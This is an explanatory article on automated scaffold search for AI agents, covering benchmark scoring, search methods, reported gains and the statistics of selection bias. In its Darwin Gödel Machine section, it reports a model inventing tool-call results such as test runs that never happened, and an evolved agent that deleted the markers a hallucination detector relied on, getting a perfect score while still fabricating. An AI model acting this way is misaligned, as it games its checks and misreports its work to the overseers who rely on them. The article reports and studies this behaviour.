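# Automated scaffold optimization: does it reveal a model's real capability or overfit the evaluation?

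## What a scaffold is and why its score can rise

A large language model takes in text or images and produces text. To repair a program, search a folder or play a game, it needs other software to present the task, carry out the model's commands and feed back the results. This software is the scaffold, which many developers call a harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as prompts, tools, memory, verification routines and control logic. Changing any of these can change a test score a great deal, even though the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

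Until recently, people improved scaffolds by hand: they read the records of failed runs, guessed at the cause and edited the scaffold. Scaffold search automates this with a loop that proposes scaffolds, scores them on tasks and uses the scores to propose others. The model or program that writes the new versions is called the meta-agent. Developers report large gains from these loops with the model unchanged. Such a gain may mean that the model had abilities the old scaffold failed to bring out. It may also mean that the loop found a way to do well on one particular set of tasks.

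### One coding task from request to answer

Suppose a user types, "The date parser crashes on 29 February. Fix it." The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's sentence. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and its input, in this case a shell command to print the file that holds the parser. The scaffold checks that the user's permissions allow the command, runs it, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The model next replies with an edit to the file, then with a command to run the project's tests. A test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt, and the model writes a second edit. Once the tests pass, the model replies with an ordinary message that the parser now handles leap years. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains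 that in Codex, the company's coding agent, such a message ends the turn and returns control to the user, though the main product is usually the changed code.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that the model does the reasoning, while the harness, or scaffold, executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends. Each of the scaffold's jobs can be designed in different ways. On a long task, the history outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to drop or summarise some of it. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI learned some of its methods for this from bugs that users reported. A scaffold might also reject a final message until the tests have run, save notes for the next task, or start three attempts and keep one. The starting scaffold that Wang and colleagues used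 for coding agents is minimal, with the command line as its only tool and no lasting memory.

### Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-3

Two benchmarks recur in the evidence on scaffold search. Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, gives agents tasks to complete at the command line. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced the release of its second version and of Harbor, the software that runs it. Harbor's catalogue lists example tasks such as assembling proteins for synthesis, debugging asynchronous code and resolving security vulnerabilities. Each of the 89 tasks has its own container (an isolated software environment), a human-written solution and automatic tests. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the tests check the state of the container after the agent finishes. One task is worth about 1.1 points, so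 a 10-point gain means about nine more tasks solved.

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, keeps the 89 tasks and repairs 28 of them. The release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026) report that outside dependencies had changed under nine tasks and that eight had resource limits too tight for some valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query while its tests expected Spark SQL. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that the repairs alone raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, with model and scaffold both fixed, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed. Scores on 2.0 and 2.1 are therefore not comparable. By September 2026 the best entry on the 2.1 leaderboard was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex scaffold, at 87.4% (Snorkel AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*). Terminal-Bench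 has since reached version 4.0 and no longer includes tasks that all the latest models solve five times out of five.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. In each game, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and acts through a few keys or clicks, without instructions or a stated goal. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are deliberately easier than the rest, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in them. Academic researchers generally have only the public games to work with, because the foundation does not release the other two sets for general academic use.

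The scoring rule, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent's number of moves with that of people seeing the game for the first time. For each level the foundation takes the median player among those who finished it (the upper of the two middle players if the number is even). If that player needed $h_\ell$ actions on level $\ell$ and the agent needed $a_\ell$, the agent earns

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right),$$

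and an unfinished level earns zero. Matching the human count gives 1, taking twice as many actions gives 0.25, and taking ten times as many gives 0.01. This is the official scorer's formula as *VISTA* (2026) sets it out. The foundation's report prints a version that squares after applying the cap, which would let a level earn 1.32.

Later levels count for more. In a game of $n$ levels of which the agent finishes the first $k$, the game score is

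$$S = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right),$$

so an agent that finishes four levels out of five cannot get more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it played them. The benchmark score is the mean over games.

Only moves inside the game count as actions. Tool calls, reasoning steps and internal retries do not, according to ARC Prize's documentation. RHAE therefore penalises blind trial and error in the game, but a scaffold can use ten times the computation between two moves without lowering its score. Frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Experimenters now have to choose weaker models to see a difference between scaffolds.

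### Attempts and task sets

Language models rarely produce the same output twice, so one run of a benchmark is a sample. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at task $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, with $N$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_{ij}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, r_{ij}.$$

Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over the attempts. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in $k$ attempts. If every attempt at every task has an independent 30% chance of success, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 83%, since $1-0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. Both figures describe the same model and scaffold, but the higher one is useful only when something, such as an automatic test, can pick out a successful attempt.

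A search also requires dividing the tasks into three sets. Results on the search set guide the loop, which produces many scaffolds. The final scaffold is chosen using the selection set, and the test set is used only to report its score. (The older machine learning terms are training, validation and test set.) Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 selection tasks and 34 test tasks. The last two sets are so small that one task changes the selection score by 10 points and the test score by almost 3.

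### Four sources of a higher score

The gain people hope for is a reusable improvement, one that also helps on tasks not used in the search. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described one such change. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other condensed long histories. People found these settings without a search program, but they illustrate what a search should find. Neither setting contains facts about a particular game, so there is decent reason to expect them to help on other tasks.

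A new scaffold may also do more work per task, through extra attempts, longer reasoning or a round of checking. The benefit is real, but the old scaffold might have gained as much from the same extra work. That is test-time scaling, which needs no new design. Buchanan and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, replacing the Codex scaffold with Terminus-2 lowered the same OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the gap came mostly from a shortage of time rather than from the scaffold's quality.

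A scaffold's score can also rise because the scaffold fits the particular tasks it was searched on. It can accumulate advice that is true only of those tasks, for instance that one container lacks a certain package. In the extreme case, called leakage, the scaffold contains the answers themselves. As a warning, the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately built a scaffold that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying the recorded moves of human players, which doesn't require a model. Such recordings are easy to get, because ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* came with 342 step-by-step human replays of the same games.

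The rest of the increase is luck. If a search runs thirty scaffolds and keeps the top scorer, luck probably raised that scaffold's score. Thirty identical copies would also produce a top score above their common average.

An invented example combines the four. A model solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks with its original scaffold, which makes one attempt at each. A search scores thirty scaffolds on those same tasks and finds one that reaches 60%. That scaffold makes two attempts at each task and keeps the one the model judges better. The developers then measure again, with enough repeats to average out the noise, and include new tasks of equal difficulty.

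| Measurement | Score | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, as the search reported it | 60% | |
| Winner, same tasks, fresh runs | 57% | 3 points of luck |
| Winner, new tasks | 55% | 2 points of fitting |
| Original scaffold, two attempts, new tasks | 53% | 2 points of reusable improvement |
| Original scaffold, one attempt, new tasks | 50% | 3 points of extra computation |

Half of the 10 points remain on new tasks, and 2 of them come from better design. Real cases are harder to divide up. A second attempt may help the new scaffold more than the old one, and then the size of each part depends on the order in which the parts are subtracted. Noise is a bigger problem. A single run over 100 tasks with a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than any of the four parts.

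Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses search programs to choose the settings and structure of a learning system, which engineers would otherwise tune by hand. AutoML researchers faced the same question years earlier, because their programs also tried many candidates on a fixed dataset and kept the highest scorer. That candidate's lead might have come from extra computation, chance or overfitting to that data.

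### Latent capability

The latent capability of a model with fixed weights is what it can do on new tasks of a given kind once it has a suitable scaffold, whether or not a standard test shows it. "Suitable" hides two quantities that have to be stated. Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the kind of task, $\mathcal{H}$ for the class of permitted scaffolds, $B$ for the budget per task, and $R_B(x,h)$ for the result on task $x$ with scaffold $h$ within that budget, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

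$$C(\mathcal{H}, B) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\left[R_B(x,h)\right].$$

The quantity means little unless $B$ is specified, because an agent with unlimited attempts and an automatic test to check them could solve many tasks by brute force. The gap between Codex and Terminus-2 also depends on $B$, existing at one value and vanishing at another.

Without limits on $\mathcal{H}$, the scaffold that reaches the maximum might be one that forwards every task to a stronger model or to a person. Requiring new tasks rules out the replay trick, but it doesn't rule out this scaffold, or one full of strategies that people wrote for one type of game, which *ARC-AGI-3* classes as "domain-specific overfitting". A scaffold of the second kind can do well on games its designers never saw, but much of the intelligence it shows would come from the designers.

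Even among reasonable scaffolds, the choice of class can change the score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of runs on the semi-private games. The foundation's standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes, and Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. A second scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and Astra's best score with that one was 99.9%. Extra spending cannot explain the difference, since the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one about $26,000. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels, which seems right. The lower score is a fair measure of performance with scaffolds that discard hidden reasoning, but a poor guide to what a customer using OpenAI's own software would get.

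A score on new tasks, once luck is averaged out, is a lower bound on latent capability, because nobody can try every scaffold in the class. In the foundation's early tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one that researchers had built for ARC-AGI-3. On BP35 it scored 0.0% both ways. Neither game is among the three that the foundation names as the builders' targets, so TR87 looks like successful transfer and BP35 like failed transfer, although the foundation read the results as evidence that engineered scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games. The score without the scaffold on TR87 badly understated what the model could do, and we don't know whether another scaffold would have worked on BP35.

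## How scaffold search works and what its developers report

Most published methods of scaffold search run some version of one loop, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls "sample-evaluate-iterate":

```
archive = starting scaffolds, with their scores and logs on the search set
repeat N times:
    material    = the part of the archive that the meta-agent may read
    h           = a new scaffold that the meta-agent writes from material
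    if h does not run: repair it or throw it away
    score, logs = run the fixed model with h on the search set
    add h, score and logs to archive
winner = the scaffold in archive with the best score on the selection set
report the winner's score on the test set
```

Usually a strong model acts as the meta-agent and a cheaper one attempts the tasks, because the task runs account for most of the cost. The methods differ in what the meta-agent may rewrite, how much of the archive it reads and which older scaffold it starts from. They also differ in which tasks they use for the last two lines. Many use the same tasks to guide the search and choose the winner, and some also report the final score on those tasks.

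### What each search may change and what it sees

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes an early version of the loop. The meta-agent gets a framework of under 100 lines, with basic functions such as calling a model, and writes a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. The archive normally starts with well-known hand-written designs, such as chain-of-thought (asking the model to reason step by step) and a debate between several copies of the model. In each round, the meta-agent reads the archived code and scores, describes a new idea, writes it as code and revises it twice. If the code crashes, the meta-agent can try up to five times to repair it. It sees scores but not the detailed logs that would help explain why a design did badly. The meta-agent is prompted to propose "interestingly new" agents, and weak designs stay in the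 archive so that later ones can borrow from them.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches over workflows, which are fixed sequences of model calls joined by code. The meta-agent may change the prompts and the joining code but not the model or its settings. It can also use ready-made blocks, such as one that samples several answers and picks among them. The method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which lines of play to explore further. In *AFlow*, each node of the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is one modification.

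Before the search, AFlow runs an empty template five times on the validation questions and keeps those with the most variable results. A question that the model always gets right cannot separate two workflows, although the questions that remain are also the noisiest. In each round the program draws a workflow to modify from the $n$ eligible ones, which are the top scorers and the original template. A workflow with score $s_i$ has probability

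$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The first term gives every workflow some chance, and the second favours high scores. The meta-agent sees which earlier changes to that workflow helped, along with logs of predicted and correct answers, and makes one new change. AFlow scores the result five times and stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the leaders stop improving.

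In both methods the meta-agent never changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. Its search starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and a tool that can only overwrite whole files. Since modifying an agent is a coding task, each agent in the archive can write its own successor. The program first picks a parent. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then studies the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent implements in its own code. The child attempts 10 tasks, and moves on to larger sets if it does well. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive.

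The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score $a$, as a fraction of tasks solved, and on its number $c$ of working children. It is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight is 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20% of them. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents. Agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

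*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that vary this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of whole lineages of agents. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task, so its scaffold search is task-specific.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave the meta-agent much more to read. The meta-agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, can open the full code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate as ordinary files. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens (pieces of text) of logs, far more than the model can process at once, so the meta-agent searches for what it needs. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. It may rewrite the whole scaffold, and it chooses which earlier design to build on.

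Two methods from late 2026 build on this one. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full archive but brings back a tree search to pick the parent from the five best candidates so far. It also supplies a library of reusable parts, such as code for memory or for condensing long outputs. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe that a meta-agent that only reads logs often misdiagnoses failures. In their test, a model that read the logs of runs with a planted error located the faulty step, or one next to it, only 57.3% of the time. VERSE extends existing search methods by letting the meta-agent run a draft on a few training tasks before submitting it, and a task counts as fixed only if it passes twice. Between rounds, the meta-agent may also rewrite its own prompts and tools.

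### The reported gains

| Search and tasks | Model attempting the tasks | Candidates | Baseline → winner | Did the scored tasks guide the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS, school mathematics (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 30 | Best hand-written agent, 39.0% → 53.4% | No |
| AFlow, average of six benchmarks (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini | up to 20 | Best hand-written method, 76.0 → 80.3 | No |
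| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | Starting agent, 20.0% → 50.0% | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, full Polyglot | o3-mini | 80 | Starting agent, 14.2% → 30.7% | Some of them |
| Meta-Harness, text classification (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-120B | 40 | Best hand-written scaffold, 40.9% → 48.6% | No |
| Meta-Harness, olympiad mathematics | Five models | 109 | No retrieval, 34.1% → 38.8% | No |
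| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 60 in a typical run | Terminus-KIRA, 74.7% → 76.4% | Yes |
| HarnessFlow, average of six benchmarks (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-5.4-mini | 15 per benchmark | Starting scaffolds, 58.6% → 69.5% | No |
| VERSE, preliminary study (Wang, Ge and colleagues) | Qwen3.8-27B | 6 rounds | Starting scaffold, 34.0% → 41.1% | No |

Every row shows that some scaffold scored higher than the baseline. Where the scored tasks were new, this is evidence about the model, because the weights did not change. It is much weaker evidence about the search. To credit the search with the gain, we would need to know how the same number of independent scaffold drafts would have scored, and whether the winning scaffold simply does more work per task.

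The sizes of the gains can't be compared either, because the baselines differ so much. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is over an agent that Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately kept simple, while the 1.7-point gain on Terminal-Bench is over a scaffold that engineers had already tuned for that benchmark.

Wang, Ge and colleagues write that many scaffold optimizers use the same benchmark for the search and for the reported results (a "yes" in the last column). They cite five examples, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering, a 2026 method for coding agents by Lin and colleagues.

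### Question answering

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search for each subject, with GPT-4 as the meta-agent. In mathematics and reading comprehension, they used 128 questions for the search and 800 others for the test. The mathematics score rose by 14.4 points, far more than the uncertainty of about 3.5 points on each score. Reading comprehension scores rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The gains were only 3 to 4 points in graduate-level science and on a test of general knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggest that these gains were smaller because GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the questions, and rearranging its calls could not supply that knowledge.

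The gains seem to carry over to some new tasks but not all. The best mathematics agent also scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a second set of school problems not used in the search, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-written agent. In science, the three transferred agents scored between 28.6% and 29.9%, slightly below the best hand-written agent's 31.6%.

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues makes the size of the mathematics gain harder to interpret. When they started the search with an empty archive, it found an agent that scored 67.5%, 14.1 points more than the best agent from the standard search. They suggest that starting without human designs encouraged more varied ideas. But the difference could also be due to chance, and one run of each kind is too few to tell which explanation is right.

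Hu and colleagues report weaker results on ARC, an older collection of grid puzzles from which ARC-AGI-3 takes its name. The best agent solved 13.7% of 60 test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-written design, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The search did not use the test puzzles, but Hu and colleagues scored all 25 candidates on them and used those scores to pick the three agents they then tried with other models.

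That ARC agent can also use far more model calls than the strongest hand-written design, which samples five answers and combines them. The agent's published code writes five solutions, collects comments on each from a simulated human and three simulated experts, revises each solution three times and makes a final decision, which can take 41 model calls per puzzle. It is unknown how much of the 5.7-point difference would remain if both designs had 41 calls.

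*AFlow* reports relative improvements of 5.7% over hand-written methods and 19.5% over ADAS, equal to 4.3 and 13.1 points. The improvement over hand-written methods was measured on test questions that the search did not use and averaged over three runs, so it is reasonably good evidence of a modest gain. The improvement over ADAS is hard to trust, because ADAS averaged 67.2 in Zhang, Xiang and colleagues' rerun, while a single direct call to the same model averaged 72.8. A search that normally starts with chain-of-thought in its archive shouldn't score below a direct call, so something about the rerun probably put ADAS at a disadvantage.

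The workflows also depended on the model. GPT-4o mini scored 94.7% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the best workflow AFlow found for it. It scored 90.8% with the workflow AFlow had found using DeepSeek-V2.5, slightly less than with two of the hand-written methods.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations and an agent that gamed its score

SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues in Python projects for an agent to fix, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured the winner twice on Polyglot. It scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, up 24 points from 14.0%, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, up 16.5 points from 14.2%. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the others must have been smaller than 16.5 points. There is no second measurement for SWE-bench, where the 50.0%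 comes from tasks that guided the search.

SWE-bench carries an additional risk of leakage because the prompt that o1 receives when diagnosing a failure contains the benchmark's private tests for that task. But the prompt also instructs o1 to propose improvements that would work for any project, and the changes that Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe are general. The most successful line of agents gained tools that display selected lines and replace a single piece of text. These agents also began to make several attempts at each task and have a model choose the best, which uses more computation per task.

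Some of the improvement did carry over between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which is the best evidence in the paper for a reusable improvement. The Polyglot agent made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Replacing the model gave equally mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent 19.0%. The Polyglot agent raised the same model's score on Polyglot from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as signs of generality, which seems too generous for the 1.2-point gain on Polyglot.

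They also ran the search with parts of it removed (ablations):

| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed meta-agent instead of self-modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modify the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |

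The archive matters most, because without it one bad modification damages every agent that follows. Self-modification matters less, since a fixed meta-agent achieved 19 points of the full method's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 8-point lead over a variant that always modifies the best agent is probably real, though it amounts to four tasks. The ablations don't include a random-search baseline, which would make 80 independent modifications of the starting agent and keep the best.

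In a separate experiment, an agent gamed its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, such as a list of passing tests that it had never run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the search to eliminate this behaviour. Their software put markers in the record of every real tool call, and a detector looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate an imitated call. One agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, so the detector found nothing although the invented results continued. This agent had been told not to change the markers and could not see the detector's code. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see that code.

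People caught this by reading the winning code. A benchmark's hidden tests are harder to disable than a marker, but the search loop selects for higher scores whether they come from a repair or a trick.

### Meta-Harness on three kinds of task

Lee and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from text classification. A model sees labelled examples one at a time, updates its notes, and then names the criminal charge in a case, a disease from its symptoms, or the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The scaffold the search found averaged 48.6% on unseen examples, 7.7 points more than ACE, the best hand-written scaffold. Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%, while chemistry fell from 16% to 14%. Longer prompts cannot explain the gain, because the new scaffold added 11,400 tokens of context and ACE added 50,800.

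On nine other datasets not used in the search, the scaffold averaged 73.1% and ACE averaged 70.2%. The scaffold's lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9.

This experiment also included a random-search baseline, which is rare in developers' reports. Every method could evaluate the same number of candidates. On the search set, the best independently drafted candidate from random search scored 44.2%, compared with 43.3% for OpenEvolve and 40.2% for GEPA, both established optimizers, and 45.6% for TTT-Discover. Meta-Harness reached 56.7%, but its best candidate scored only 41.3% when Lee and colleagues withheld the logs and left only code and scores. In this experiment, then, Meta-Harness's advantage came from reading the logs of earlier runs, and several elaborate searches without that access did no better than random search. The full version of Meta-Harness also used far more computation for reading,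 so the methods had equal budgets only in the number of evaluations.

For mathematics, the search produced a method for retrieving worked examples from a collection of over 500,000 solved problems. Lee and colleagues searched on 250 problems and tested on 200 others at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.7 points across five models. They describe these models as held out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to help choose the scaffold. It gained only 3.0 points, so excluding it raises the average to about 5.1.

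The choice of baseline is a bigger problem, because the 4.7-point gain is relative to a model with no retrieval. A standard retriever that supplies five similar problems gained 4.0 points, and a simple keyword search gained 3.4. The automated design gained only about 1 point more than these methods, which are easy to set up, although unlike the standard retriever it didn't lower the score of any of the five models.

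Lee and colleagues searched for a scaffold and scored it on the same 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They started from two strong public scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold they found scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a difference of about one and a half tasks. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, against 35.5% for the best competitor on the leaderboard, a difference of about two tasks. Lee and colleagues call this setup a "discovery problem" and argue that holding tasks back from such a small, expensive benchmark would have weakened the search too much.

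The developers checked for overfitting by reading the code and automatically searching it for task-specific text. This would catch a stored answer or a task's name, but not a general-looking rule that was kept because it happened to suit three of the 89 tasks. One such rule would be enough to produce a two-task lead.

### Searches with a sealed test set

Hong and colleagues split each of six benchmarks once, into about 100 tasks for the search and 200 for the test, and the meta-agent never saw the test tasks. The benchmarks cover customer service, online shopping, web research, programming and app use. The starting scaffolds averaged 58.6%. From these same scaffolds, with 15 candidates each, HarnessFlow averaged 69.5% and Meta-Harness 65.5%. Meta-Harness's gain of about 7 points on unseen tasks in a rival's experiment is better support for it than its own Terminal-Bench result.

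Scores rose by 21.7 points on online shopping but by only 4.2 on the hard programming set. HarnessFlow's scaffolds outscored Codex, which averaged 64.8%, and cost less than half as much to run, so higher spending per task does not explain their lead. The main comparison lacks a random-search baseline, such as 15 independent drafts, which would have been easy to add.

Hong and colleagues also report that the best candidates averaged 74.2% during the search, 4.7 points above their score on the sealed tasks. A developer without a sealed test set would have published the higher score. Some of the gap may exist because the split happened to put easier tasks in the search set.

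Wang, Ge and colleagues went further and used separate tasks for all three steps: 110 to guide the search, 50 to choose the winning scaffold and 108 for the final score. All are real software issues from a collection that grows every month, and the test tasks are newer than the others. The meta-agent receives a summary of results on the 50 selection tasks, so only the final 108 are completely hidden from it. VERSE improved all four search methods they added it to. Its best scaffold solved 42.3% of the test tasks, and the strongest competitor solved 39.2%. On 107 even newer tasks across five programming languages, with most tasks not in Python, the lead grew, with scores of 37.7% and 29.3%, whereas overfitting to the search tasks should have shrunk it.

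The preliminary study by Wang, Ge and colleagues also shows, by accident, how much scores can vary when the same code is evaluated twice. In one run, the meta-agent could rewrite its own tools but could not test its drafts. None of its scaffolds beat the starting one on the selection tasks, so the procedure returned the starting scaffold unchanged. They had already evaluated that scaffold three times on the test tasks, with an average score of 34.0%. When they evaluated it three more times, the average was 31.8%.

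## Why the best score found in a search is too high

Wang, Ge and colleagues' unchanged scaffold scored lower the second time by chance, and it could just as easily have scored higher. But the top scorer in a search probably benefited from luck, so its score overstates its true performance. The average overstatement is the selection bias, also called the winner's curse.

### The expected maximum

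Suppose a search produces $k$ scaffolds that would all solve the same share $p$ of tasks in the long run. Each measured score is $p$ plus an error, whose typical size is the standard error $s$. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, scaffold $i$ scores $\hat p_i = p + sZ_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best score is then $p$ plus $s$ times the largest $Z_i$, so on average it is too high by

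$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat p_i\right] - p = s\,m_k, \qquad m_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)\right].$$

The largest of $k$ draws is below a value $z$ only if all $k$ draws are, which happens with probability $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging over that density gives

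$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz.$$

With one scaffold, $m_1 = 0$, so there is no bias. With two, $m_2$ is 0.56. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tabulates values that work out at 1.16 for five scaffolds and 2.25 for 50. Growth is slow after that, reaching only 3.24 for 1,000 scaffolds, because each new scaffold has to beat a best score that luck has already raised.

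The bias is largest when all candidates are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that true differences between candidates can only reduce it. If one scaffold is far better than the rest, it wins whether or not it is lucky, so winning is weak evidence of luck.

### An example with 89 tasks

Suppose that every scaffold attempts its own set of 89 tasks (the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0), drawn at random from a large pool, and that each scaffold has a true success rate of 70%. The standard error is

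$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{89}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}.$$

The best of five scaffolds will look 5.6 points better than it is, and the best of 50 will look 10.9 points better. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest score found in the search would typically be about 81%.

Real searches run every scaffold on the same tasks. Suppose the model always solves 50 of the 89 tasks, never solves 14, and solves each of the other 25 half the time. The expected score is still about 70%, but now only the results on those 25 tasks can vary. The number solved among them has a variance of $25 \times 0.25 = 6.25$, so its standard deviation is 2.5 tasks, or 2.8 percentage points.

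| Tasks | Standard error | Bias, best of 5 | Bias, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random tasks for each scaffold | 4.9 points | 5.6 points | 10.9 points |
| The same 89 tasks for each scaffold | 2.8 points | 3.3 points | 6.3 points |

### Rerun noise and task-sampling noise

The two standard errors differ because they include different kinds of luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the result on task $i$ as $x_i + \epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the model's average result on that task over many attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one attempt. For $n$ randomly drawn tasks, the variance of the score is

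$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon_i$. The $\sigma_i^2$ term produces rerun noise, the change from one run to the next on the same tasks. The $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ term produces task-sampling noise, which arises because another 89 tasks might have been easier or harder. In the example, rerun noise is 2.8 points and task-sampling noise about 4.0, and the squares add up: $2.8^2 + 4.0^2 \approx 4.9^2$.

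Rerun noise alone is the right measure of how much a scaffold's score might change if we ran the same tasks again. But nearly everyone who quotes a benchmark score wants to know how well the scaffold would do on other tasks of the same kind, and for that both kinds of noise matter. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) criticises the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench because they include only rerun noise.

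Five attempts at each task would lower rerun noise to 1.3 points and the bias of the best of 50 scores from 6.3 points to 2.8. But uncertainty about scores on other tasks would remain above 4 points however often the developers repeated the runs.

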